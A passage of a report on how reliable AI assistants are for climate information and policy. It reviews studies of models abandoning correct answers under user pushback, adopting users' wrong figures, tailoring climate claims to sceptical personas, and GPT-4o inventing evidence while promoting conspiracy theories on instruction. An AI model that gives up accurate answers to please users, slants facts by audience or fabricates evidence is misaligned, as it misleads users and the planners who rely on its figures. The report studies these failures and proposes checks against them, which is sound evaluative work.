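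Format errors are the most common failure but probably the least dangerous, because the call doesn't run and the system can detect the problem. A call with the wrong date or coordinates may run normally and return a real measurement for another day or town. When a model makes no call, it answers from memory, which is especially unreliable for local figures.

Errors also carry over from one tool to the next. To answer a question about rainfall in a town, the agent looks up the town's coordinates and then uses them to request the data. If it confuses two towns with the same name, the rainfall total, the trend and the flood warning will all be for the wrong town, though otherwise accurate. An answer that gives the coordinates, dates and dataset beside the figure at least lets a local official notice the mistake.

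## Keeping a correct answer when the user disagrees

A user may reject an answer even if it is accurate and well sourced. A steady assistant changes its answer when the user offers evidence, but not when the user only expresses displeasure or states an identity or belief. Agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

Testing whether a model is steady rather than stubborn takes two conversations. Suppose a planner asks for the top of AR6's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under intermediate emissions. In the first conversation, the assistant wrongly answers 0.96 metres, and the planner replies that the Summary for Policymakers gives 0.44–0.76 metres. The assistant should check the figure and correct itself. In the second, it correctly answers 0.76 metres, and the planner replies only, "I don't think that's right." The assistant should check again, keep the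 figure, explain where it comes from and ask what the planner has read. Both tests are needed because a model can pass the first by always giving way and the second by never doing so.

An objection without a supporting reason is still weak evidence of a mistake, and how much it should count depends on how often the model is right. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is right 92% of the time, 1,000 answers will draw 48 justified objections and 92 mistaken ones, so about two-thirds of the objections will be mistaken. If the model is right only half the time, 86% of the objections will be justified. An objection is therefore a good reason to check again, especially on local figures, but seldom a reason to reverse a well-established finding.

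### Fifteen models under pressure

In the study they presented in November 2026, the UNESCO and UCL researchers tested whether 15 models would keep their correct answers when challenged. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Under this sustained pressure, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, Das reports. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some ended up agreeing with false statements, such as that the main cause of climate change is something other than carbon dioxide.

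About eight in ten of these reversals came at the first disagreement, according to Global Issues. Kitson misreads this figure, writing that eight out of ten models changed their answers when users mildly disagreed. Kitson also reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly, so a fall of 31 to 35 points means they lost 34–39% of their right answers. If eight-tenths of those losses came at the first disagreement, a single objection overturned roughly three right answers in ten.

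That is still a lot of reversals for an objection that contains no information. Most of the reversals came before the researchers had offered any evidence, real or fake, so belief in a made-up study can't explain them. A model that does accept a made-up study may be gullible rather than sycophantic, since a careful person could be fooled too.

The experiment does not show how often assistants abandon correct answers in ordinary conversations. Real users often accept an answer, ask about something else, or object because the answer is wrong. If users objected to 5% of correct answers and the model abandoned 30% of those, it would abandon only 1.5% of its correct answers overall. The share would be much higher among people who distrust climate science, because they would object more often.

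The researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model would correct a wrong answer when a user challenges it.

Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, blames a "design flaw" that gives models an incentive to agree. Earlier research partly supports this. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Sharma and co-authors traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings that developers use in training. Raters tend to reward agreement, so models learn to agree. The paper also cites work by Wei and co-authors in which further training on simple artificial examples reduced sycophancy.

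### Plausible numbers are harder to resist

A smaller test in 2025 found that models gave in to a plain denial much less often. In *EcoEval*, a benchmark of eight commercial models, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked for climate figures such as the average carbon dioxide concentration in 2024. A simulated user then either replied "I don't think that is true" or claimed to have read a different number, which was always twice the correct one. The models gave in to the plain denial in 8.3% of cases and to the alternative number in 22.8%.

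In one of these conversations, Llama 4 Scout correctly answered that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. The user replied that the answer was 180. No part of a total can exceed 100%, but the model produced meaningless arithmetic and concluded that 180% seemed to be correct.

The researchers also put wrong numbers into the questions. The models accepted a figure half the true size 31.7% of the time, one twice the true size 18.9% of the time, and one with the wrong sign 10.6% of the time. They accepted the more plausible numbers more often, which is a problem because most people's misconceptions about the climate are at least plausible.

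On 20 simple yes-or-no questions, by contrast, a wrong belief in the question made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better when the question included one. It wrongly answered that deforestation does not cause more emissions than passenger vehicles when asked neutrally, but corrected that same belief when the user stated it.

These figures are rough because GPT-4.1-mini, which scored the numerical answers, was among the models most likely to agree with users. Differences in models, questions and scoring could help explain why a plain denial made models abandon correct answers much less often than in the UNESCO and UCL experiment.

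### The wording of an objection

Which model seems least likely to change its answers can depend on how the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 760,000 times. The user objected either by stating the opposite opinion or by questioning the answer without giving a view. Each conversation had a matching version without the objection, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of objection added to the rate of changed answers.

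| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion | Mild challenge with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. A buyer who tested these four with "Are you sure?" would choose Claude Sonnet 5, but it often gave in to users who stated an opinion. Claude Opus 5, also in the study, changed little under either kind of objection.

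These results come from 240 short moral dilemmas, so the percentages don't carry over to climate questions, but one pattern probably does. The effect of both kinds of objection was nearly 40 points larger when the model's own answers were already split than when it had always given the same answer. A climate assistant may therefore keep its answer about the cause of global warming when a user objects, but readily change its answer about one town's rainfall.

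Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have a right answer. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these behaviours.

### When the evidence is in front of the model

Giving a model the relevant passage should help it keep a correct answer when the user disagrees, because it no longer has to rely on memory alone. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using 770 claims from the two most recent US National Climate Assessments. They asked 19 small open models how confident the assessment's authors were in each claim, on a four-level scale from low to very high. In some versions of the question, the user also insisted on a wrong level from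 the far end of the scale.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the models. In the last four columns, the user claimed that several researchers disagreed with the correct level, and each column adds more of the assessment's text.

| Model | Claim only, no pressure | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus authors' reasons for their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
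| Mistral 7B | 52.9 | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5 | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

Mistral lost almost all its accuracy when it had only the claim, but regained much of it when given the evidence. Llama and Gemma 3 12B became less accurate as they received the evidence and then the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that an account of what scientists don't know, on its own, leaves more room for the user's interpretation. A retrieval system that supplies a passage about uncertainties should therefore also supply its authors' overall judgement.

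The last column is the most striking. There, the models had text describing how confident the authors were, which amounted to the answer, and they still got 41–50% of the claims wrong.

However, the test may exaggerate sycophancy. The user's message ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that complied could have been following an instruction. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and each conversation contained only one challenge.

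The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 54.2% both with and without pressure when it was given only the claim. Answering "high" to everything would have scored 53.9%, so its score may have held steady only because its answers didn't depend on what the user wrote.

### How language changes the tendency

Models also agree with users more in some languages than in others. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models in 38 languages. Every model was more sycophantic in five languages that barely appear in the usual training examples, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in languages with plenty of text. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages. Sarvam-M did as well in the middle group of languages, which includes Hindi and Urdu, as in the best-resourced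 ones. Training on a language evidently helps in that language, but not in languages the developer left out.

Shah and colleagues tested the models with prompts about opinions rather than climate facts. They measured whether each model gave a higher probability to an agreeable reply than to a refusal or neutral disagreement, without having the models write replies. This method avoids penalising clumsy grammar, but its results could differ from how the same models behave in conversation.

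A model that gives in to a user may have known the right answer and abandoned it, or it may never have known the answer and deferred. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these two cases by first asking each question without pressure. They tested three models in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, all languages with a lot of training text.

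On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English when the user disagreed, but only 10% in Japanese, although it initially answered more questions correctly in English. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 16–26%, depending on the language. English is therefore not always safer than other widely used languages. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt also affected how often three commercial chatbots agreed with the user.

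A model that gives a wrong answer from the start needs a different remedy from one that abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The UNESCO and UCL researchers found lower accuracy in Swahili than in English, so a Swahili speaker is more likely to get a wrong first answer, and telling the model to keep that answer would only preserve the error. Pokharel and Agrawal found that asking a model to reason step by step, or to work through the question in English first, reduced sycophancy more than telling it to resist pressure.

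But reasoning only partly solves the problem. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions based on real online searches. When the user stated a wrong belief, turning reasoning on made all three models less likely to retreat from a right answer into uncertainty, but more likely to adopt the user's error if they had started out uncertain. An explicit instruction against sycophancy raised one model's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

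### Answers tailored to the user

An assistant can also adjust its answers to a user who hasn't disagreed with anything. In December 2025 the campaign group Global Witness published a test of this, *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*. Its staff introduced themselves to Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI as one of two people, without mentioning the climate. One liked scientists, supported Covid lockdowns and trusted mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred online influencers.

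Meta AI gave both people much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some climate sceptics to the second person, but warned that scientists dispute many of their claims and restated the consensus that humans are changing the climate. Grok gave the first person reasonable information, but told the second that the climate crisis was "uncertain" and recommended "climate truth-tellers". It also cited a UN projection of a 15% calorie shortfall under net zero policies, but Global Witness could not find this projection.

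The test was very small, with 42 main answers from three chatbots that each answered seven questions for each of two people. The published method mentions no repeat runs, and the campaigners judged the answers themselves. None of the questions asked for a scientific fact. Two were requests for social media posts, and one asked what the user would find most interesting about the COP30 climate conference, which encourages a tailored reply. The results show that large differences can occur, but not how often they do.

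News coverage obscured the differences between chatbots. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) places ChatGPT "close behind" Grok, but the answers Global Witness quotes differ greatly. Listing a sceptic with a warning is a much smaller fault than presenting one as a reliable guide.

Some tailoring to the user is useful. ChatGPT told the second person that investing in efficiency can make economic sense even for someone who doubts the mainstream view of climate change. This appeals to the user's interests without changing any facts. An assistant can reasonably choose its examples and emphasis to suit the user, as long as it gives every user the same account of what scientists have found.

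Grok also offered to make its posts for the second person more outrageous. Lechtenbörger and colleagues tested similar requests more systematically by asking the models in EcoEval to invent climate data for tweets, newspaper articles and scientific papers. On average, the models refused 17–21% of requests for material denying climate change and 9–23% of requests for material exaggerating it, depending on the format. Only Claude 4 Sonnet refused more than half. Users who make such requests know the content is false, so it misleads the people who read it later.

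### When the developer changes the answer

A developer can also steer a model's answers for all its users. In 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok's answer included both the risks identified by US science agencies and the claims of people who play those risks down. ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same question with a plain yes. Dessler said earlier versions of Grok had not promoted fringe views in this way. Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who specialises in climate issues, found misleading claims in about 10% of Grok's answers.

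When asked about the change, Grok replied that its developer, xAI, had taken steps to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views such as climate scepticism. This reply is the article's only direct statement of the aim, and it is weak evidence because a chatbot generates an account of its own training the same way it generates any other answer. xAI did not comment. Its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly agreed with complaints that Grok was too liberal and promised to change it. His statements make deliberate steering plausible but do not show that anyone at xAI gave instructions about the climate.

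A push-back test would not detect this kind of steering, because a model can give every user the same slanted answer and defend it against all objections. Grok changed its answers the most in Global Witness's test, but later in 2025 Grok 4 was among the models least likely to adopt a user's wrong number in EcoEval. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok, and EcoEval used developer access rather than the public chatbot. Even so, a chatbot's resistance to a false number is weak evidence of how it selects which views to present.

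### Balance and false balance

Some of Grok's answer was defensible. Whether a threat is "urgent" depends partly on what people value. When a reporter repeated the question, Grok added that the planet would survive and that people and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks, and many scientists would probably agree. But Grok was wrong to treat well-established findings and long-rebutted objections as two sides of an open debate.

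An assistant therefore has to work out what kind of question it is answering.

| Question | Kind of question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Have people caused the recent warming? | Established finding | State the finding and explain the evidence |
| Could the Atlantic circulation collapse this century? | Unsettled science | Give the main expert views and why they differ |
| Should oil companies attend UN climate talks? | Mainly values | Set out the main positions fairly |
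| Is adapting cheaper than cutting emissions? | Both evidence and values | Give cost estimates, then the value choices behind them |

Grok answered a question like the last one by citing Bjørn Lomborg, who argues that adaptation costs less than drastic emission cuts. An assistant may report his argument, but it should also explain which economists dispute it, what he counts as a cost, and how much weight he gives to people who will live a century from now. People who agree on how much the world will warm can still reach opposite conclusions if they count different costs or give future people different weight.

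Models can also be too one-sided on questions of values. EcoEval asked models to design a climate policy by choosing settings for 16 measures from the En-ROADS simulator, without telling them what the policy should achieve. The models mostly chose settings that would lower emissions, with exceptions including taxes on nuclear power and bioenergy. Lechtenbörger and colleagues scored the choices by their effect on emissions, so the result shows which way the models lean but not whether they would treat competing goals fairly. Someone who wants rapid emission cuts may still oppose nuclear power because of its cost or waste. An assistant that recommends a policy should say which goals it has assumed.

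A user's values can be a good reason to change a recommendation. If the planner objects that the town can't afford a high sea wall and would rather accept occasional flooding in the car park, the assistant should suggest a lower wall, but its sea-level projection should stay the same.

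## How wrong answers affect readers and decisions

A confident error harms nobody until somebody relies on it. The argument that such errors cause harm therefore rests on four claims about people:

1. They put climate questions to assistants.
2. They can't tell when an answer is wrong.
3. They believe the wrong answer.
4. They act on it.

Each step from a wrong answer to a decision depends on the ones before it, so the proportions multiply. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question and 10% of them get a confident error (all numbers here are invented). If 80% of those people miss the error, half of that group believe the answer, and 5% of the believers act on it, 20 people act on a mistake. Even with so few, the harm could be large if one of them is deciding the height of a sea wall.

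The evidence for the four claims is uneven. Chatbot use is certainly growing. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and to 58% among those under 30. But Schäfer and colleagues report that television and mainstream news are still the main sources of climate information. Someone who gets a wrong answer about the cause of global warming has probably heard the right one elsewhere. They are much less likely to have heard the right figure for a particular harbour.

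### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers can judge a model's answers. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now out of date, and the test was not about climate.

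The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They then scored how well readers and models separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
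|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities indicated likely errors fairly well, but readers could not get that information from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgement. In a second experiment, the researchers compared long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short ones (34 words) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but readers' score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Good climate answers often need extra sentences to give the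 scenario, baseline and range, but a wrong answer of the same length will look just as thorough.

Readers had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers overestimated the models less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

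But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but did not know enough to find a better one. A clear warning would help a planner most if it also included where to check the answer.

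The set-up differed from ordinary use in two ways. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. They also told participants not to look up the trivia answers. People at home can search, but it is unclear how many do, since many use a chatbot to avoid searching.

Information can also seem more believable in a conversation than on a page of text. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in two experiments that used both accurate and partly inaccurate information. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found it only for false texts, which readers rated as more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an online article.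 Discussion forums had a similar effect, so the cause may be conversation in general rather than AI. On average, readers still rated true information above false information in every format.

### Who believes the answer

People who miss an error may still not believe the answer. Schäfer and colleagues cite surveys from Germany in 2023 and Switzerland in 2025 in which trust in ChatGPT as a source of scientific information was modest and depended largely on how much people trusted science in general.

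In September 2026, Wang found a similar pattern for climate questions. US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims, then rated the credibility of both the claims and ChatGPT's replies. Wang also analysed the conversation logs for features such as tone, formality, bias, appeals to authority and richness of content.

Participants' characteristics mattered most. Credibility ratings were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger. After Wang controlled for these characteristics, a positive tone and richer content were still associated with higher credibility. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change. These are correlations, so they don't show that a positive tone or richer content makes people believe an answer.

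If the pattern holds generally, accurate answers will be least convincing to the people who most need them. A wrong answer that exaggerates the danger could be most convincing to people who already accept the science, because it fits what they believe and they are more inclined to trust the chatbot. Wang did not test this possibility, but it means sceptics may not be the only people at risk.

### When a conversation corrects a belief

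Existing beliefs matter, but they can change. In several experiments, assistants have moved climate sceptics towards the scientific view, which is the best evidence that assistants can do good.

In an early experiment with GPT-3, people who doubted human-caused climate change disliked the conversation but were more supportive of the scientific consensus afterwards, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*. Business Insider India reports that the least supportive participants moved 6% towards the supportive end of the scale after an average of eight exchanges.

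*Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with a tougher comparison. Its 1,947 participants all had some reservation about climate change, most commonly that it has natural causes (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) or that climate policies will hurt the economy (8%). One group discussed their reservation with a model instructed to address it. A second group talked to the model about something irrelevant, and a third did the same and then read a standard message about the scientific consensus.

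The conversation about participants' reservations weakened those reservations, while the consensus message had no significant effect on them. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, but the conversation improved them more. The conversation also worked on Republicans, though less well than on Democrats and independents. About 35–40% of the effect remained after a month.

Other results are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Queensland found that talking with ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on sceptics, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*. Remshard and colleagues report that those effects had disappeared after two weeks. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes another study, in which ChatGPT made people less certain of most of the false political beliefs tested, but not of those about the causes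 of climate change.

The experiments used different models, instructions and measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. Lasting change is possible. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on the political opinions of UK adults remained after a month, close to the share in Czarnek and colleagues' study. Together, the studies suggest that one conversation can modestly shift climate sceptics' views, and that part of the shift sometimes lasts for weeks.

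Conversations with AI seem to reduce belief in conspiracy theories mainly through the content of the AI's arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several explanations for the effect. When researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument, the conversations lost most of their effect. Presenting the exchange as a debate made little difference, and belief still fell by about 12 points.

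### The power to correct is also a power to mislead

Factual claims persuade people who believe them, even when the claims are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

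| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | –12.1 |
| Standard safeguards | +11.9 | –12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to argue accurately | +4.6 | –11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as effective at misleading people as at correcting them. The standard version promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards. People also rated the misleading arguments as stronger than the corrective ones and said they learned more new information from them.

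Accurate information did have some advantages. With the model's safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a conspiracy theory changed their confidence in it by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Corrections also reduced false beliefs. One participant was 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails (chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft) to control behaviour. A conversation with the standard model, which invented evidence, raised this to 99%. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10%.

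The researchers knew whom they had misled and arranged the corrections themselves, but nobody contacts people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot at home to correct it.

The instruction to argue accurately cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds. The share of clearly false claims in arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, as judged by another AI system with web access. The remaining effect may have come partly from facts selected to give a false impression, which checking individual claims would not detect. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories, so developers can build in protection.

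These experiments tested deliberate deception about conspiracy theories. They show how much a model can change beliefs when someone steers it, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary mistakes. A single wrong sentence, such as an accidentally misstated sea-level range, may have much less influence than a whole conversation meant to persuade. But a planner who has no earlier estimate in mind has no reason to doubt the number.

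### From belief to action

For the general public, the argument is weakest on whether wrong answers change what people do. Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 US adults who were already concerned about climate change to test whether a chatbot could direct that concern towards effective action. Participants discussed climate actions with a specialised chatbot or an ordinary one, searched the web, or did nothing. The specialised chatbot had data on how much each action reduces emissions and instructions to tailor its advice.

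Everyone then ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions and said how willing they were to take them. A lower ranking error score means a more accurate ranking.

| Group | Ranking error | Intention to take high-impact actions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| No help | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The specialised chatbot led to better rankings than no help or the ordinary chatbot, but not clearly better than a web search. It raised intentions compared with a web search. The clear differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and support for climate policies did not change.

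Better rankings did not explain the rise in intentions. A chatbot might therefore motivate people without informing them, which would be worrying if its advice were wrong. But the study measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Schäfer and colleagues cite another experiment in which AI easily persuaded simulated people but hardly changed real people's behaviour.

Unlike a general reader, a government planner who asks a language model for a design figure already intends to use it, so whether an error does harm depends mainly on whether someone else catches it.

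### What model-written briefs leave out

Many officials learn about research from policy briefs, short documents that explain a study to policymakers. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, examined how well language models write them. They collected 85 papers from journals including *Nature Climate Change* and *Nature Energy*, each with a published policy brief by the same researchers. They tested 13 models on 18 tasks, from ordering sentences to writing a whole brief.

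In examples reviewed by experts, the models left out essential findings, methods and context, and added numbers or causal claims that were not in the paper. Their language was often too technical or wordy for policymakers, and their recommendations tended to be vague and poorly supported.

Omissions may be the hardest errors for a reader to notice because, unlike an invented number, they leave nothing on the page to check against the paper. If a brief leaves out how researchers reached a result, a minister can't tell whether it came from decades of measurements or one simulation. If it leaves out the emissions scenario behind a projection, the projection looks like a prediction.

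Wu and colleagues found that two common automatic measures, which compare a text with a reference version, failed to capture the quality of a brief. They used a model as a judge instead, which also has weaknesses. They also trained three open models further on 639 examples. The largest, Gemma 27B, then scored higher than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two much more general models that are now out of date. Further training can evidently help, but the examples of weaknesses don't show how often a current model would produce a misleading brief.

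### One wrong figure in an adaptation plan

A hypothetical example shows how an error could spread. A town council decides to plan for the top of AR6's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. A planner asks an AI assistant for the figure, and it answers 0.76 metres, citing AR6. The correct figure is 1.01 metres, and 0.76 metres is the top of the likely range for intermediate emissions.

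The planner copies the sea-level rise of 0.76 metres into the draft adaptation plan. To set the height of the new sea wall, engineers start with the water level in a severe storm today, 3.20 metres above a fixed reference point. They add the sea-level rise and a safety margin of 0.50 metres. We assume for simplicity that the town's land is stable, the sea there rises at the global rate, and the storm level already matches AR6's baseline.

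| | With the wrong figure | With the right figure |
|---|---|---|
| Storm level today | 3.20 m | 3.20 m |
| Sea-level rise | 0.76 m | 1.01 m |
| Safety margin | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Height of the wall | 4.46 m | 4.71 m |

If the sea rises by 1.01 metres, the wall will still hold back the severe storm, but with only half the intended margin, so the mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

An engineering review would catch some versions of this error. A reviewer would immediately question 7.6 metres, and would probably notice a figure below the national minimum, if there is one. A good reviewer would also ask about sinking land and waves, and might trace every important input to its source.

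A reviewer who only checks the calculation will find nothing wrong, because the three numbers add up to 4.46. If the council's contract specifies a rise of 0.76 metres, the reviewer may only have to confirm that the wall allows for it. Even someone who opens AR6 will find 0.76 metres there, and will catch the error only if they notice that the figure belongs to another scenario. Asking a second chatbot is less reliable than reading the row label, because it might make the same mistake.

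People also use the figure in decisions that engineers never review. The council uses it to draw a flood map, which leaves out several low streets. A planning rule then sets the ground floors of new houses 25 centimetres too low, and a school chooses a site just outside the mapped flood zone. Fixing the wall later would not change any of these decisions.

Two years later, a hospital takes the figure from the town's published plan and cites the council. The record no longer shows that the figure came from the chatbot, and another assistant could now retrieve the plan as an official source.

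An overestimate would cause different harm. If the assistant had given a figure of 1.26 metres, the town would have paid for an extra 25 centimetres of wall and perhaps refused permission for houses in safe places. Reviewers may be less likely to question a figure that looks cautious.

### Documented errors in official papers

Few established cases involve climate documents. One comes from a Canadian lawsuit that young people brought over climate change. In November 2026, an expert witness for the Canadian government said he had used ChatGPT to help compile sources and had "failed to validate one of them" (The Energy Mix, *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial*, 2026). His admission concerns a source used in court evidence rather than a wrong climate figure in a plan or policy.

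Similar errors have appeared in other official work. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

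These cases show that professionals can miss such errors, but not how often they do or whether the errors changed any decision. There seems to be no well-documented case of a chatbot's wrong climate figure leading to a badly designed sea wall or a mistaken planning rule.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that this has not happened. An invented study is fairly easy to expose, because a search will show that it does not exist, and in court the other side has a strong reason to check. A real AR6 figure from the wrong scenario is harder to catch because its source is genuine, and a council plan may never have a reader whose job is to challenge it.

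## What to require before an assistant informs policy or the public

Readers rarely notice when an answer gives a genuine AR6 figure from the wrong scenario, so someone has to check for such errors before the answer goes into a plan or onto a public website. How thorough the check must be depends on how people will use the answer. The same sentence about sea level could appear in a pupil's homework, the design for a sea wall, a minister's brief or an IPCC chapter, but a mistake in it would do more damage in some of these than in others.

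### Why the standard should rise with the stakes

By the threshold rule for single answers, an assistant should be surer of its answer when a mistake would cost more. For a whole service, the expected harm also depends on how many answers it gives and how many errors somebody catches in time:

harm = answers × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per error

Suppose a public chatbot gives a million short explanations, 0.1% of them seriously wrong, and users catch one error in ten (all numbers are invented). If each uncaught error does 1 unit of harm, the total is 900 units. A tool for coastal planners gives only 500 answers, 1% of them seriously wrong, and engineers catch four errors in five. That leaves one uncaught error, but if it leads to a sea wall being built too low, it might do 5,000 units of harm.

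Either a lower error rate or better checks can make the planners' tool safer. If engineers caught 98% of the errors, the expected harm would fall to 500 units. Only a lower error rate can make the public chatbot safer, because nobody reviews its answers before people read them. A use can therefore need a very low error rate even when the stakes of each answer are low.

### Requirements for four uses

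A confident error counts as severe if it contradicts an established finding or would change a decision. The limits in the table are judgements, not official standards, and a developer could defend somewhat different ones.

| Use | What to test | Tolerable error | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Established facts, stated certainty and steadiness under objection, in every language offered | Small slips; severe errors in fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 | The developer before release, then outside testers |
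| Local adaptation advice | Place, period, scenario and baseline; whether the assistant admits that data are missing | A few centimetres or tenths of a degree; no unchecked figure in a design | An engineer or climate service, using the original data |
| Policy brief | Support for each claim, and what the brief leaves out | Clumsy wording in the draft; no wrong number or invented source in the final version | Someone who has read the underlying research |
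| Scientific assessment | Coverage of the literature, balance and confidence levels | Many faults in the draft; none that reviewers have left unresolved | Named authors, then outside reviewers |

For general explanations, testers should report results for each language separately, since a good average could hide a much higher error rate in Swahili. They should also challenge both right and wrong answers to see whether the assistant changes them.

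For local advice, the tolerance for error should be set in physical units. If a sea wall has a margin of half a metre, an error of 2 centimetres hardly matters, but losing 25 centimetres of that margin by using the wrong scenario does matter. The engineer should work out the figure from the data before looking at the assistant's answer, to avoid just confirming it.

A policy brief combines many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can leave an error in the brief. If each claim is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a brief with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The checker should also list the study's essential findings and conditions before reading the brief, because the list makes a missing scenario easier to notice.

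Scientific assessment can tolerate the worst drafts from an assistant, even though its final text must meet the highest standard, because specialists will rework the draft and others will review it. The danger is that the assistant misses a relevant study and none of them see it. Testers can measure this by choosing, say, 50 papers that any good assessment would cite and counting how many the assistant finds.

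People can also reuse an answer for a different purpose, as when a planner pastes a chatbot's general explanation into an adaptation plan. The developer can't see this happen, so a council needs a rule for its own documents, such as requiring a named person to check every figure in a plan against the original source.

### Compared with what?

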